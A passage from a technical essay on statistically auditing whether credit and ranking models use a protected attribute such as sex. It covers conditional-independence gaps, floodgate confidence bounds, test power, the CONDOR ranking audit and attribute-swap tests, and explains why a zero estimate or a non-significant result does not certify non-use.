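r − b = E[(m(A,Z) − m(A′,Z))²]

As with the gap, effects in opposite directions can't cancel. Vebman proves that r = b if and only if the average decision doesn't depend on A once Z is known. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the fairness criterion called conditional statistical parity, which requires that people with the same Z be approved at the same rate whatever their sex. The proof requires that every combination the shuffling produces can occur in the population. If A and Z were two yes-or-no variables that never took the same value, there would be no decisions from which to learn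 m(0,0).

The measure gives the right answer in the cases above when D is the model's score. A and Z determine the score, so b is zero and m is f. For the model that returns 0.4 or 0.6 according to sex, r is 0.02. For f = 0.5Z + 0.1A, r is 0.005, which is twice the output gap because A is independent of Z. For the lender that never asks for sex, r is zero, even though the gap for repayment is positive.

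Vebman's own application is to interruptions by US Supreme Court justices. The data cover oral arguments since 1982, divided into 677,294 short exchanges between one justice and one advocate. The "decision" is the number of interruptions per thousand words the advocate speaks, and its median is 6.8. Cai and colleagues had earlier compared the average rates for men and women and reported a clear and consistent gender effect.

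Vebman controlled for the advocate's experience and whether the justice eventually voted for the advocate's side, and used a regression less sensitive to outliers. Ten of the 21 justices interrupted women significantly more often than men, and one interrupted them significantly less often. The estimated difference was under two interruptions per thousand words for 19 of the 21. For 11 justices, gender ranked above both experience and the justice's vote on the reliance measure.

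Some of the estimates of r − b were negative, although the true value can't be. Vebman attributes this to errors in the fitted model. The result that r = b only when there is no dependence holds for the true conditional mean, but the study had to use a fitted linear formula instead. With a fitted formula, the cancellations in the equation from Fisher and colleagues can return, so an estimate of zero is no more reliable than a negative one.

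An auditor who can query a computer model doesn't have this problem, because they can get its score for any combination of A and Z. An importance of zero measured on those scores can then mean that the model doesn't use A, provided that women and men in the population overlap enough in Z.

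## When does a zero measured on the model's own output mean non-use?

When the target is the model's own score, the gap is the variance of the score among people with the same Z, averaged over Z.

For an attribute with two values, the gap is, as before, the average of p(1 − p)d², where p is the share of women among people with a given Z. For a score, d is D(Z) = f(1,Z) − f(0,Z), the difference that sex makes to the score. The formula follows because the average score in the group is f(0,Z) + pD. Each woman's score is (1 − p)D away from that average and each man's is pD away, so the variance is p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D², which simplifies to p(1 − p)D². Averaging over Z gives

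gap = E[p(Z)(1 − p(Z))D(Z)²]

The gap is zero only if every profile, apart from a set with total probability zero, has D = 0, p = 0 or p = 1. So a zero gap means that swapping the applicant's sex leaves the score unchanged in every profile that includes both women and men. It gives no information about profiles that include only one sex or that nobody has.

If the output is a yes-or-no decision, D² is 1 when a swap flips the decision and 0 otherwise. If every profile also has equal numbers of women and men, the gap is a quarter of the swap rate.

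The gap doesn't detect differences in spread, as with the loan recoveries, but that doesn't matter here because a fixed model's score has no spread among people with the same A and Z. If the gap is zero, the score is a function of Z alone for everyone in the population, so it is conditionally independent of A given Z.

### The general theorem

Raskutti and colleagues prove a more general result, their Lemma 1, for a target that some function f of the inputs determines. Under four conditions, the target is conditionally independent of an input exactly when f ignores that input, except on a set of cases with probability zero. The lemma suits a continuous attribute such as age, for which the conditions are:

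- **Determinism:** The target equals f of the inputs, with no noise.
- **Regularity:** With Z fixed, f is absolutely continuous in age. Roughly, adding up the slope of f between two ages gives the whole change in f between them.
- **Rich support:** Among people with the same Z, age has a probability density that is positive almost everywhere in the range where it occurs.
- **Non-redundancy:** Z does not determine age.

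One half of the proof starts from a model that ignores age, meaning that the slope of f in age is zero for almost everyone in the population. Rich support implies that the slope is zero at almost every age in the range, and regularity then implies that f is constant over that range. The target is therefore the same for everyone with a given Z, so it is independent of every other variable given Z.

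Auditors need the other half, which starts from conditional independence. Among people with the same Z, age alone determines the target f. If f varied among them, knowing someone's age would reveal its value, so f and age would not be independent. f is therefore constant with probability 1. Rich support extends this to almost every age in the range, and the slope there is zero.

The model's output is a good target because a fixed model's score is a deterministic function of its inputs, while repayment is not.

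Regularity excludes sudden jumps. A decision tree that subtracts 0.2 from every score at age 60 and above has a slope of zero at every age except 60, even though it uses age. The proof needs regularity only because it measures use by the slope. The auditors' half shows that f is constant at almost every age before using the slope, so its conclusion holds for trees too.

Without rich support, the conclusion would cover fewer ages. If everyone with a certain profile were either 30 or 60, independence would show that the model scores those two ages equally, but not how it scores a 45-year-old. Rich support already implies non-redundancy, since age would have no density given Z if Z determined it.

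The lemma doesn't apply directly to sex, which has neither a density nor a slope. For a two-valued attribute, determinism and overlap are enough, where overlap means that p is strictly between 0 and 1. If a profile z includes both sexes and the score is independent of sex within it, then f(1,z) must equal f(0,z). This result covers the whole population only if overlap holds at almost every Z.

For an attribute with more than two values, such as race, non-redundancy isn't enough. Every value has to occur in every profile. If a profile includes only white and Asian applicants, Z doesn't determine race, but a gap of zero doesn't show how the model would score a Black applicant with that profile.

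### When women and men rarely share a profile

Suppose a model adds 0.2 to every woman's score, so D is 0.2 everywhere. If half the people in each profile are women, the gap is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. If Z includes occupation and other details, so that each profile is either 2% or 98% women, the gap falls to 0.0196 × 0.04, or about 0.0008. If Z determines sex, the gap is 0. The model uses sex equally in all three cases, because swapping any applicant's sex would change their score by 0.2.

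The middle case could easily mislead an auditor, because both sexes occur in every profile and the formal condition holds. With a tolerance of 0.001 for the gap, the auditor would pass the model in this case but fail the same model in the first population.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call this shrinkage "correlation bias". They note that correlation between the inputs changes the true value of the gap, whereas it makes a linear regression coefficient harder to estimate without changing its true value.

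In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that a zero for a duplicated input is technically correct, since dropping the input doesn't reduce accuracy. They worry that users will take it to mean that the function doesn't depend on the input. In one of their examples, the target is β times the first of d identical inputs, plus noise. The gap for that input is 0 and its Shapley value is β²/d. Their "decorrelated" measure, which is defined as if the inputs were independent, is β², but any confidence interval for it is infinitely wide because the inputs never differ from each other in the data. They think the sensible conclusion is that nobody can estimate the importance of such an input, though they call this a matter of opinion.

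That conclusion is right for someone who has to learn the function from data, but not for an auditor who can query the model.

Dividing the gap by the average of p(1 − p), as Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest, helps only partly. The result is a weighted average of D² that gives the most weight to profiles with equal numbers of women and men. Suppose half the applicants have profiles with equal numbers and D = 0, and the other half have profiles with 2% women and D = 0.2. The plain average of D² is 0.02, but the weighted average is about 0.003. If Z determines sex, the gap and the average of p(1 − p) are both zero, so the ratio is undefined.

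An example from Raskutti and colleagues shows why logs alone can't establish whether a model uses an input. Two inputs are always equal in the data, and the model returns ½x₁ + ½x₂. A model that returned x₂ alone would give the same output in every real case, so each input in the first model is conditionally independent of the output given the other. But the first model returns 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and 1 for (2, 0), so it uses x₁.

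They also simulated a milder version with 18 inputs. Twelve were pure noise, and the other six formed three pairs of near-copies, with both members of each pair affecting the target equally. With 500 cases, leave-one-covariate-out importance gave all six scores about as small as those of the noise inputs. Permutation importance, applied to the true function, gave the near-copies high scores.

Much of the theory assumes that this problem doesn't arise. Reyero Lobo and colleagues, for example, assume that no input is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out repeated inputs first if necessary. Filtering is reasonable for a scientist, who needs only one copy of the information. But if an auditor removed the sex column because the title column already revealed it, the audit would no longer test the sex column.

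Verdinelli and Wasserman also consider leaving out the inputs in Z that are strongly correlated with A, which they describe as "somewhat ad-hoc". For an auditor, this creates the opposite error. Suppose a lender takes 0.1 off the score of anyone with the title Ms and never uses the sex column. The gap for sex is zero when Z includes the title. If Z leaves out the title and there are equal numbers of women and men, the gap is 0.0025, and the lender appears to use sex directly.

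### When the auditor's file is incomplete

An omitted input can also hide direct use of the protected attribute. Suppose a lender approves women who already have an account with it and rejects women who don't, and does the reverse for men. Let W be 1 if the applicant has an account and 0 otherwise, and suppose the two values are equally likely and independent of sex and everything else in the file. The decision is then A XOR W, apart from the choice of whether 0 or 1 means approval. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

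If the auditor's file doesn't include W, women and men with the same recorded Z are each approved half the time. The gap is therefore 0, even though swapping the sex on any application would flip the decision. Once the auditor adds W to Z, D is 1 or −1 in every profile. With equal numbers of women and men, the gap is then 0.25, the highest possible for a yes-or-no decision.

The gap without W is exactly zero only when W is a fair coin, but it can greatly understate the model's use of the protected attribute even when W is not. If 40% of applicants have an account, the approval rates of women and men differ by 20 percentage points. The gap is then 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 without W and still 0.25 with it.

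An auditor can look for this failure by comparing people with identical records. Without W in the file, the recorded inputs don't determine the decision, so Lemma 1's determinism condition fails, and two women with identical records can get different decisions. Such a difference means that either the file is incomplete or the model makes random choices. If everyone in the population with the same recorded A and Z gets the same output, this kind of cancellation can't occur. But in a file with many variables, few people have identical records, so the auditor may find no pairs to compare.

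If W were a fresh coin toss by the model rather than a fact about the applicant, it would be less clear whether the model uses sex. Every woman and every man would have the same chance of approval, and it would be hard to say who had been wronged. But swapping an applicant's sex would still flip the decision if the auditor held the toss fixed. The definition of non-use applies to a fixed function of the inputs, so it would have to be extended to cover a random model.

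Vebman expects incomplete files when a person makes the decisions, since people often rely on private information, and suggests reporting reliance as a range instead of a single number. In a simulated admissions office, 17% of the 10,000 applicants didn't answer the researchers' survey. The researchers could assume that all of them were rejected or that all were admitted, so each estimated chance of admission became an interval about 17 percentage points wide. Among the students who responded, the officer clearly relied on race and on sex more than on test scores, but the ranges for race and sex overlapped. Intervals that wide could never show that two groups had equal chances.

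Recording more inputs can make overlap worse. Extra information can't make sex harder to predict, so each variable the auditor adds to Z lowers the average of p(1 − p) or leaves it unchanged. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that their difficulty with correlated inputs is the same as the overlap problem in causal inference, where researchers want to compare treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike. Use may go undetected in a short file because effects cancel, and in a full file because hardly any profile includes both sexes. An auditor who has only logs can't avoid this conflict, but one who can query the model can use the full file, because the model supplies the other half of each comparison and no matching applicant is needed.

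### Which values should replace A?

The gap can be written as half the mean squared difference between each person's score and their score after A is redrawn from people with the same Z. If everyone with a given Z is a woman, every new draw is also a woman, so the score never changes. The alternative, used in Vebman's measure, is to draw the new value from the whole population. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) compare the two versions in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The versions differ only in where the new value of A comes from.

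If half of all applicants are women, a free draw changes the recorded sex half the time in any profile, so the free version is a quarter of the average of D². For the model that adds 0.2 to women's scores, it is 0.01 in all three populations, including the one where Z determines sex. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the free version is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the input. (The draws still use real people's Z, so this means for almost every Z in the population.)

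They also show that, for a model that predicts its target perfectly, permutation importance under squared error is exactly twice the corresponding index. Every fixed model predicts its own output perfectly, so an auditor can correct permutation importance by measuring it against the score instead of repayment. For the lender that took ten points off every woman's score, permutation importance was zero when measured against repayment but is 0.005 when measured against the score.

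#### The case for realistic inputs

Despite that result, Borgonovo and colleagues want analysts to stop using free replacement, because it produces "impossible data" such as retired children or people who left school before they were born. Hooker and Mentch (2019) make the same complaint in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend on how its algorithm happens to extrapolate.

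Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in simulations with ten inputs, five of which had equal coefficients. When two of those five were correlated at 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above the other three in random forests and neural networks, but not in linear models. They then trained forests on 200 cases in which only one of two correlated inputs affected the target. The forests' predictions mostly followed the relevant input where there was plenty of data, but also depended on the irrelevant one away from the data.

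*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) recommends evaluating models only on inputs that satisfy the constraints linking real inputs to one another, because combining values from different people usually breaks those constraints. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) grants that free replacement isolates a model's response to an input, but warns that the results may be misleading when inputs are highly correlated. The analysts in its study still found explanations clearest when the method drew every missing input separately, which breaks the constraints most severely.

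#### The case for any input the model accepts

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) replies that a model's behaviour on unusual inputs is part of what this kind of method is meant to measure, so it isn't an error in approximating something else. This is a good answer for an auditor. Hooker and Mentch want to learn how the world produced the data, so for them the forest's dependence on the irrelevant input is a mistake. But an auditor certifying the forest would want to know that it does depend on that input.

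Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between free replacement and replacement that respects correlations depends on the application. In one of their two main examples, about a bank, they trained a model of loan default on data from LendingClub, a lending site, and ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley values computed with each kind of replacement. They then set the top-ranked inputs to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster under the ranking from free replacement, because the other ranking gave credit to inputs that were merely correlated with the ones the model used. In their other example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and replacement that respected the correlations found more of the right genes.

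*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same division in fairness auditing, where free replacement gives credit only to inputs the model uses. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives how differently the two kinds of importance respond to correlation, and does not favor either. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also reject a general rule that importance must ignore correlation. They argue that someone interested in unique contributions to house price predictions might want to give floor area and number of rooms less credit because the two overlap.

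Much of the disagreement disappears when the purpose is to certify non-use. Such a certificate describes the model's formula, so free replacement is the right choice. Conditional replacement, which keeps inputs realistic, also protects real people less than it seems to. If 2% of the people with a given profile are women, it gives almost no weight to how the model treats those women.

The objection is stronger when the swapped record really is impossible. Suppose two lenders keep records that include both sex and title, which always agree. One scores every man 0.9 and every woman 0.8. The other scores everyone 0.9, but lowers the score to 0.6 if sex and title disagree, to flag faulty records. The gap is zero for both lenders, and every swap changes the score at both. Both models therefore use sex under the definition of non-use, but only the first gives women lower scores than men, since every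 real applicant at the second lender has scored 0.9.

An auditor can tell the two lenders apart by looking at the direction of the changes. At the first lender, a swap raises a woman's score by 0.1 and lowers a man's by 0.1. At the second, it lowers everyone's by 0.3. Averaging the squared differences discards the direction, so an auditor who finds a large average should look at the individual swaps before accusing anyone.

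Free replacement still leaves some inputs untested, because it changes A but takes Z from real applicants. Raskutti and colleagues define their global measure of use as the largest change in output that changing A can cause, across all inputs the model accepts. If a lender's code subtracts 0.5 from women's scores for one profile that no applicant has ever had, that measure is 0.5, while the gap and its free version are both zero.

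## Why is a zero estimate, a zero lower bound or a non-significant test not a certificate?

The true gap describes a whole population, but an auditor has only a sample, and a sample can give an estimate of zero when the true gap is positive. Suppose an auditor swaps the sex on 100 applications and no decision flips. The estimated swap rate is 0%, but if the true rate were 3%, about one such sample in twenty would still show no flips.

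Confidence bounds and hypothesis tests account for this uncertainty. But most are designed to detect effects, so a zero lower bound or a non-significant result usually means only that the method didn't detect one.

### How floodgate arrives at a zero

Zhang and Janson designed their method, floodgate, to give a lower confidence bound for the square root of the mMSE gap. They wanted to measure newly discovered relationships, and they applied it to the link between genetic mutations and platelet counts in data from the UK Biobank. The method has four steps:

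1. The analyst chooses a working regression function μ(A,Z), which is a guess at the conditional mean m = E[T|A,Z]. Any algorithm can supply it, and it may be badly wrong, but it must not depend on the data used in steps 3 and 4. Analysts usually split the data and fit μ on one half.
2. A new quantity, φ(μ) = E[Cov(m, μ | Z)] / √E[Var(μ | Z)], takes the place of √gap. If the fraction is 0/0, it counts as 0.
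3. For each record in the other half of the data, the analyst computes R = T × (μ(A,Z) − E[μ(A,Z) | Z]) and V = Var(μ(A,Z) | Z). The average of R estimates the top of the fraction, and the average of V estimates the square of the bottom.
4. The 95% lower bound is L = max{R̄/√V̄ − 1.645 s/√n, 0}, where n is the number of records and s/√n is the standard error of the ratio.

The method works because φ(μ) never exceeds √gap, so a lower bound for φ(μ) is also a lower bound for √gap. The value of φ(μ) is √gap times the correlation between μ and m among people with the same Z, and a correlation is at most 1.

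In the earlier coin example, A matters only when Z = 1, and √gap is about 0.071. Different working functions give very different values of φ(μ):

| Working function μ | φ(μ) |
|---|---|
| The true conditional mean | 0.071 |
| A | 0.050 |
| A when Z = 0, and 0 when Z = 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 |
| −A | −0.050 |

The lower bound would tend to be zero in the last three rows, even though A matters as much there as in the first two.

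Zhang and Janson prove that L is at most √gap with probability at least 95%, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. T and μ must have finite twelfth moments, which scores between 0 and 1 always have. The theorem makes no assumption about how T depends on A and Z. However, computing R and V requires the distribution of A given Z, which for sex is the share of women at each value of Z. An analyst might know it from a randomised experiment or estimate it from a large set of records without outcomes. If the estimate is wrong, L can be too high.

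Even a good working function can give a zero lower bound when data are scarce. With μ = A, about four in five samples of 100 records give L = 0. Samples need about 380 records before half of them give a positive bound.

If μ ignores A, V is 0 for every record and L is 0 regardless of the data. This can easily happen with the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Zhang and Janson simulated 1,000 inputs, of which 30 affected the target. However they split the sample, the lasso gave looser bounds than ridge regression, which keeps every coefficient. If an auditor's lasso drops sex, the auditor knows before looking at the second half of the data that the bound will be zero. The bound is also zero for any working function if Z determines sex, as a column of titles such as Mr and Ms does.

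The gap is never negative, so zero is always a valid lower bound. Zhang and Janson point out that analysts may lower any floodgate bound, even to zero, without making it invalid. This is harmless when the aim is to find important variables, but it means a consultant could report a valid lower bound of zero for sex without opening the lender's files.

### Tests that presume non-use

A test of conditional independence assumes that sex adds no information about the target once Z is known. When the target is the model's output, this assumption is what the lender wants to prove. The data can provide evidence against it, but failing to reject it may only reflect a small sample.

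Suppose that, among applicants with the same recorded details, a lender approves 80% of men and 70% of women. If the auditor has records for 50 of each, a standard test at the 5% level detects the difference only about one time in five. With 1,000 of each, the test almost always detects it, so the same lender would usually pass the smaller audit and fail the larger one.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a "no-power zone", in which a group is too small for a test to reject fairness. It recommends calculating the smallest disparity a test could detect in a group of a given size. A pass would then be much more informative, because readers would know how large a disparity the audit might have missed.

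Researchers sometimes offer non-significant results as verification. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) constructs a hidden attribute that is meant to be independent of sex and race, and checks this on three datasets. In every setting, the p-value was above the paper's threshold of 0.01. The p-value is the probability of data at least as surprising as those observed if the attribute were independent. A threshold of 0.01 makes this check easier to pass than the usual 0.05 would, although it is the stricter choice when looking for an effect. The paper also estimates the strength of the dependence and notes that researchers commonly treat values below 0.001 as negligible. Setting a tolerance is closer to what a certificate needs, but an estimate below the tolerance doesn't show that the true value is below it.

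### Why conditional independence is hard to test

More data would help in the example above because all the applicants shared one profile. The problem is much worse when Z is continuous, because hardly any two applicants have the same Z.

A test has valid level 5% if it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whichever conditionally independent population the data come from. Its power is the probability that it detects a given violation. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that when Z is continuous, a test with valid level 5% has power of at most 5% against every violation. An auditor who ignored the data and flagged 5% of lenders at random would detect violations at least as often.

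The theorem holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded. The protected attribute and the target can be binary, so the theorem covers sex and loan decisions. But it assumes that the null hypothesis includes every conditionally independent distribution with a continuous Z.

The proof works by hiding one variable inside another. Suppose a lender uses sex and a test often detects this. Shah and Peters construct a second population in which the last digits of a number in Z, such as income, encode the applicant's sex. In this population sex adds nothing once Z is known, because Z already reveals it, so the test raises a false alarm whenever it reports that sex is used. But the records differ so little from the originals that the test reports this almost as often. A test that rarely raises a false alarm in the second population must therefore rarely detect the use of sex in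 the first.

A test with valid level can't detect some violations of conditional independence, including some that aren't tiny. Shah and Peters show that some of these violations differ from every conditionally independent distribution by about 1/24 or more in the probability of some event.

Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, considers tests with a weaker guarantee. For each conditionally independent population, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5%, but the amount of data needed may have no upper limit across populations. Every such test still detects some violations barely more than 5% of the time, no matter how much data the auditor collects. Sutherland also constructs a test that eventually detects every violation above a chosen threshold. But the amount of data it needs depends on the unknown population, so an auditor can't tell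 whether a pass means that any violation is below the threshold or that the sample is too small.

These results have exceptions. If Z takes only discrete values, an auditor can compare women and men within each profile, though this rarely helps when files are long, because few applicants share a profile. Valid tests with real power also exist if the auditor knows the distribution of A given Z, as floodgate requires, or if the relationships between the variables change smoothly with Z. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for lending, since a tiny difference in income is unlikely to reveal someone's sex.

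A test is therefore reliable only when its assumptions hold. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, traced many failures of a popular family of tests to errors in estimating the averages of the two variables given Z. In one of their simulations, a test that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time raised them 21% of the time.

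*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) found both false alarms and low power in existing tests, using real data on car insurance in four US states. The question was whether premiums depended on a neighbourhood's minority status after accounting for drivers' risk. To measure false alarms, the paper shuffled premiums among similar risks, which should have removed the dependence. Two existing tests still reported dependence almost every time. A third raised fewer false alarms but had too little power. The paper's own test did better, but an insurer free to choose the test could have picked one that rarely detects dependence.

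Some tests also miss certain kinds of dependence no matter how much data they use. Shah and Peters propose predicting both A and the target from Z and then checking whether the prediction errors tend to rise and fall together. This test measures the expected conditional covariance, an average in which opposite effects can cancel. The earlier lender lowers women's scores at low incomes and raises them equally at high incomes, so it can pass at any sample size.

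### CONDOR, an audit of rankings

*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) introduces CONDOR, a method for auditors who can't query a model. The auditor sees a ranking of people, such as job applicants, with their protected attributes A and task-relevant attributes Z. The null hypothesis is that the ranking is independent of A given Z.

CONDOR first measures how similar each pair of people is in Z, in A and in rank. It then removes the part of the similarities in A and in rank that Z can predict, a step known as residualisation. The Protected Attribution Score is the correlation between the two remainders, and it runs from 0 to 1.

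CONDOR uses a conditional randomisation test to judge whether a score is surprisingly high. The auditor fits a model that predicts A from Z and uses it to draw a new protected attribute for each person, leaving Z and the ranking unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues repeat the draw 1,000 times and recompute the score each time. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the real one. The test is exact only if the model of A given Z is correct.

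Ferrara and colleagues tested CONDOR on rankings where they set the weight β of the protected attributes. With 1,000 simulated people, the p-values were high when β was 0 and below or close to 0.05 when it was positive. They also used real data on 6,172 defendants assessed with COMPAS and 48,842 people in Adult, an income dataset. When they replaced the protected attribute with random noise, CONDOR correctly found no dependence, but two of the three competing methods found some. This is decent evidence that CONDOR can detect the use of protected attributes without many false alarms.

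The paper reads too much into a non-significant result. It correctly tells the auditor to report "no evidence of residual use", but it then combines CONDOR with a test of whether A and the ranking are related when Z is ignored. If neither test rejects, the paper counts the audit as passed and concludes that A has no influence. It also says that passing CONDOR "rules out direct discrimination".

The paper's own experiments contradict this. For the COMPAS defendants, Ferrara and colleagues built a score that gave weight β to a prediction from the protected attributes alone and weight 1 − β to a prediction from the task-relevant ones, then added noise and ranked people by the result. When β was below 0.5, none of the methods detected any influence, which the paper describes as correct. But whenever β is above zero, the score uses the protected attributes by construction. The effect may have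 been small, since a prediction from sex alone takes only two values. In that case, the tests showed that the use was hard to detect, not that it was absent.

Cancellation is a separate problem. Suppose the earlier lender, which approves women with an account and men without one, ranks applicants instead. It puts those it would approve in the top half of the list and orders each half at random. As before, half of all applicants are women, and half of each sex have an account.

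CONDOR would miss this even if the account were in the auditor's file. The link between sex and rank is equally strong with and without an account but has opposite signs. The score averages over the two groups, so its true value is zero. Ferrara and colleagues prove that conditional independence implies a score of zero, but this example shows that the converse is false.

The second test wouldn't help, because women and men are equally common at every rank overall. The paper calls it "causally impossible" for a ranking to be related to A given Z but unrelated to A overall, yet this lender's ranking is both. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that two variables can be independent only if no causal path connects them, but effects along a path can cancel.

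Ferrara and colleagues applied CONDOR to five real datasets, using each dataset's target column as the ranking. Most protected attributes appeared to have no influence, but race in Adult appeared to have a direct one. Adult's target column records whether people have high incomes, so this finding is about incomes, not any model's output. Without approximations, CONDOR's running time grows with the cube of the number of people. Auditors therefore have a practical reason to use smaller samples, which make a pass more likely.

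### When the changes balance

A test can also miss a model's use of a protected attribute because it measures the wrong thing. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four kinds of model to predict whether people released from prison would reoffend, using data from the US National Institute of Justice. One check was an attribute-swap test on race. Joshi reports that the data contain 250,000 records, but the swap tables add up to 25,750 (10,949 for white people and 14,801 for Black people).

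The table shows how many predictions changed in each direction between the two classes, and the p-values that Joshi reports.

| Model | Changes, white people | p-value | Changes, Black people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 and 15 | 0.78 | 27 and 14 | 0.052 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 265 and 0 | below 0.001 | 0 and 354 | below 0.001 |
| Random forest | 136 and 153 | 0.33 | 208 and 184 | 0.24 |
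| Gradient boosting | 230 and 48 | below 0.001 | 84 and 355 | below 0.001 |

Joshi defines the absence of causal discrimination as f(1,z) − f(0,z) = 0, which is the same as non-use. But the p-values come from McNemar's test, whose null hypothesis is that changes in the two directions are equally common. The test ignores everyone whose prediction stayed the same and treats the remaining cases like coin tosses. For the logistic regression and white people, it therefore measures how surprising 13 heads in 28 tosses would be. This isn't surprising at all, since a fair coin gives a result at least as uneven about 85% of the time. (Joshi used a variant of the test, for which the paper's formula gives 0.71 and not the 0.78 it reports.)

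The p-value of 0.85 gives no information about whether the model uses race. If both predictions come from the same fitted model and only race differs, any one of the 28 changes in prediction proves that f(0,z) and f(1,z) differ for that person. This proof needs no significance test, because a fixed model has no randomness that could explain the change.

The test can give a non-significant result even when a model uses race. Changing race altered the random forest's prediction for 289 white people and 392 Black people, about 2.6% of each group, yet neither p-value was significant. Even if a model changed its prediction for every person whose race was swapped, the p-value would be 1 if half the changes went in each direction.

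McNemar's test is a reasonable way to check whether changing race tends to help or harm people on balance. But even the balance in the logistic regression is doubtful. If race enters such a model as a single term, changing white people's race to Black moves all their predicted probabilities in the same direction, so any changes in predicted class should go that way too. Joshi used 250-fold cross-validation, fitting the model 250 times and leaving out a different small part of the data each time. The changes probably went both ways because race had a positive coefficient in some of the fitted models and a negative one in others. If so, the changes within each model all went one way, and the balance appeared only when Joshi pooled the results.

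Counting class changes also understates the use of race, because it leaves out any change in predicted probability that doesn't cross the cut-off. An auditor might still accept the logistic regression, since the 28 changes affected only about 0.26% of white people. The auditor would then be judging that the use of race is small enough to tolerate, which would require an upper bound on the rate of changes.

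### What the data must reject

To certify a model, the auditor has to reverse the null hypothesis and assume that the model's use of the protected attribute exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. The auditor should certify the model only if the test rejects that hypothesis. This amounts to the earlier rule that the upper confidence bound must be below the tolerance.

The tolerance can't be zero, because the null hypothesis would then include a swap rate of one in a billion, which no sample of ordinary size could distinguish from a rate of zero.

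Under this rule, a lender no longer benefits from a small sample. When 100 swaps produce no flips, the 95% upper bound on the swap rate is about 3%, so a lender who wants a certificate with a 1% tolerance has to allow more tests.

The gap for a yes-or-no decision is never more than 0.25, so a consultant can always report 0.25 as a valid upper bound without looking at the data. That bound would clear a lender only if the tolerance were at least 0.25. A useful upper bound has to come from data, and Zhang and Janson prove that finding one is much harder when the target is a noisy outcome such as repayment.

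## Can an upper bound on the gap be computed from noisy outcome data?

The gap for repayment can't exceed the mean squared error of any predictor that uses Z alone, without sex. The gap equals the lowest such error, E[Var(T|Z)], minus the noise, E[Var(T|A,Z)], which is the average variance of T among people with the same A and Z. Noise can't be negative, so E[Var(T|Z)] is an upper bound on the gap.

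An auditor can estimate this bound from records. Suppose everyone repays with probability 0.9, whatever their sex or finances, and the auditor predicts 0.9 for everyone. As with the hundred borrowers, the mean squared error is 0.09. The 95% upper confidence bound on that error is about 0.094 with 10,000 records and about 0.0904 with a million. The true gap is zero, but more data will never bring this bound below 0.09. With equal numbers of women and men, a gap of 0.09 would require their repayment rates to differ by 60 percentage points in every profile, so the bound rules out very little.

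Zhang and Janson prove (Theorem 2.4) that no method can do much better if it must work for every population. When A and Z are continuous, any upper bound that holds with 95% probability regardless of how T depends on them must exceed the gap by about the noise, E[Var(T|A,Z)]. This is true even if the auditor knows the exact distribution of A given Z, which is all that floodgate needs for its lower bound.

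### Why the data can't exclude a large gap

The proof in Zhang and Janson's appendix changes the population by greatly increasing A's effect within a set of Z values that has probability 1/k. If k is a million, a sample of 1,000 records has a 99.9% chance of missing the set. The gap averages squared effects, so an effect proportional to √k raises the gap by the same amount however rare the set is. A bound that is valid for every population has to cover the raised gap, even though the sample almost always looks the same as it would without the change.

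Zhang and Janson state the theorem for bounds whose coverage reaches 95% as the sample grows, separately for each population. Their proof supports it only for bounds with guaranteed coverage at a given sample size, because a growing sample eventually includes points from the rare set. The guarantee at a given sample size is the one that matters to an auditor, whose sample is fixed.

The construction also needs a target with no upper limit, such as the size of an insurance claim. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that for such targets, even a confidence interval for the ordinary average has infinite expected length if it must be valid for every distribution. Repayment, by contrast, is always 0 or 1, so changing A's effect on a set with probability 1/k adds at most 0.25/k to the gap. A yes-or-no outcome so needs a different argument, which relies on cases with continuous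 inputs never repeating.

Suppose again that everyone repays with probability 0.9, and let the attribute be age, measured exactly. In a second population, a fixed table determines whether a borrower repays, with one entry for each exact combination of age and finances. Each entry was set by a single coin toss with a 90% chance of "repays". The auditor never sees the same entry twice, so every record looks like a fresh toss, and no test can distinguish the two populations. But in the second population, among people with the same finances, age alone determines who repays, and the gap is 0.09. A bound that is valid in both populations must therefore be at least about 0.09 in 95% of samples from the first, even though the gap there is zero.

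Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study the same obstacle in a related task, giving an interval for the conditional mean of a new case. They report earlier proofs that, with continuous inputs, a 95% interval valid for every distribution must also contain the outcome itself 95% of the time. An interval from 0.88 to 0.92 contains neither 0 nor 1, so a valid method could give such intervals to at most 5% of borrowers. They add that knowing the distribution of the inputs doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about how the outcome depends on them.

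### A yes-or-no attribute

Theorem 2.4 assumes that A is continuous, but sex has two values. Zhang and Janson's rare-set proof still works for sex, since it needs only a continuous Z, both sexes in the rare set, and an unbounded target. The last condition rules out repayment, so the table argument has to be adapted for that case. The derivation in the rest of this subsection is not from their paper.

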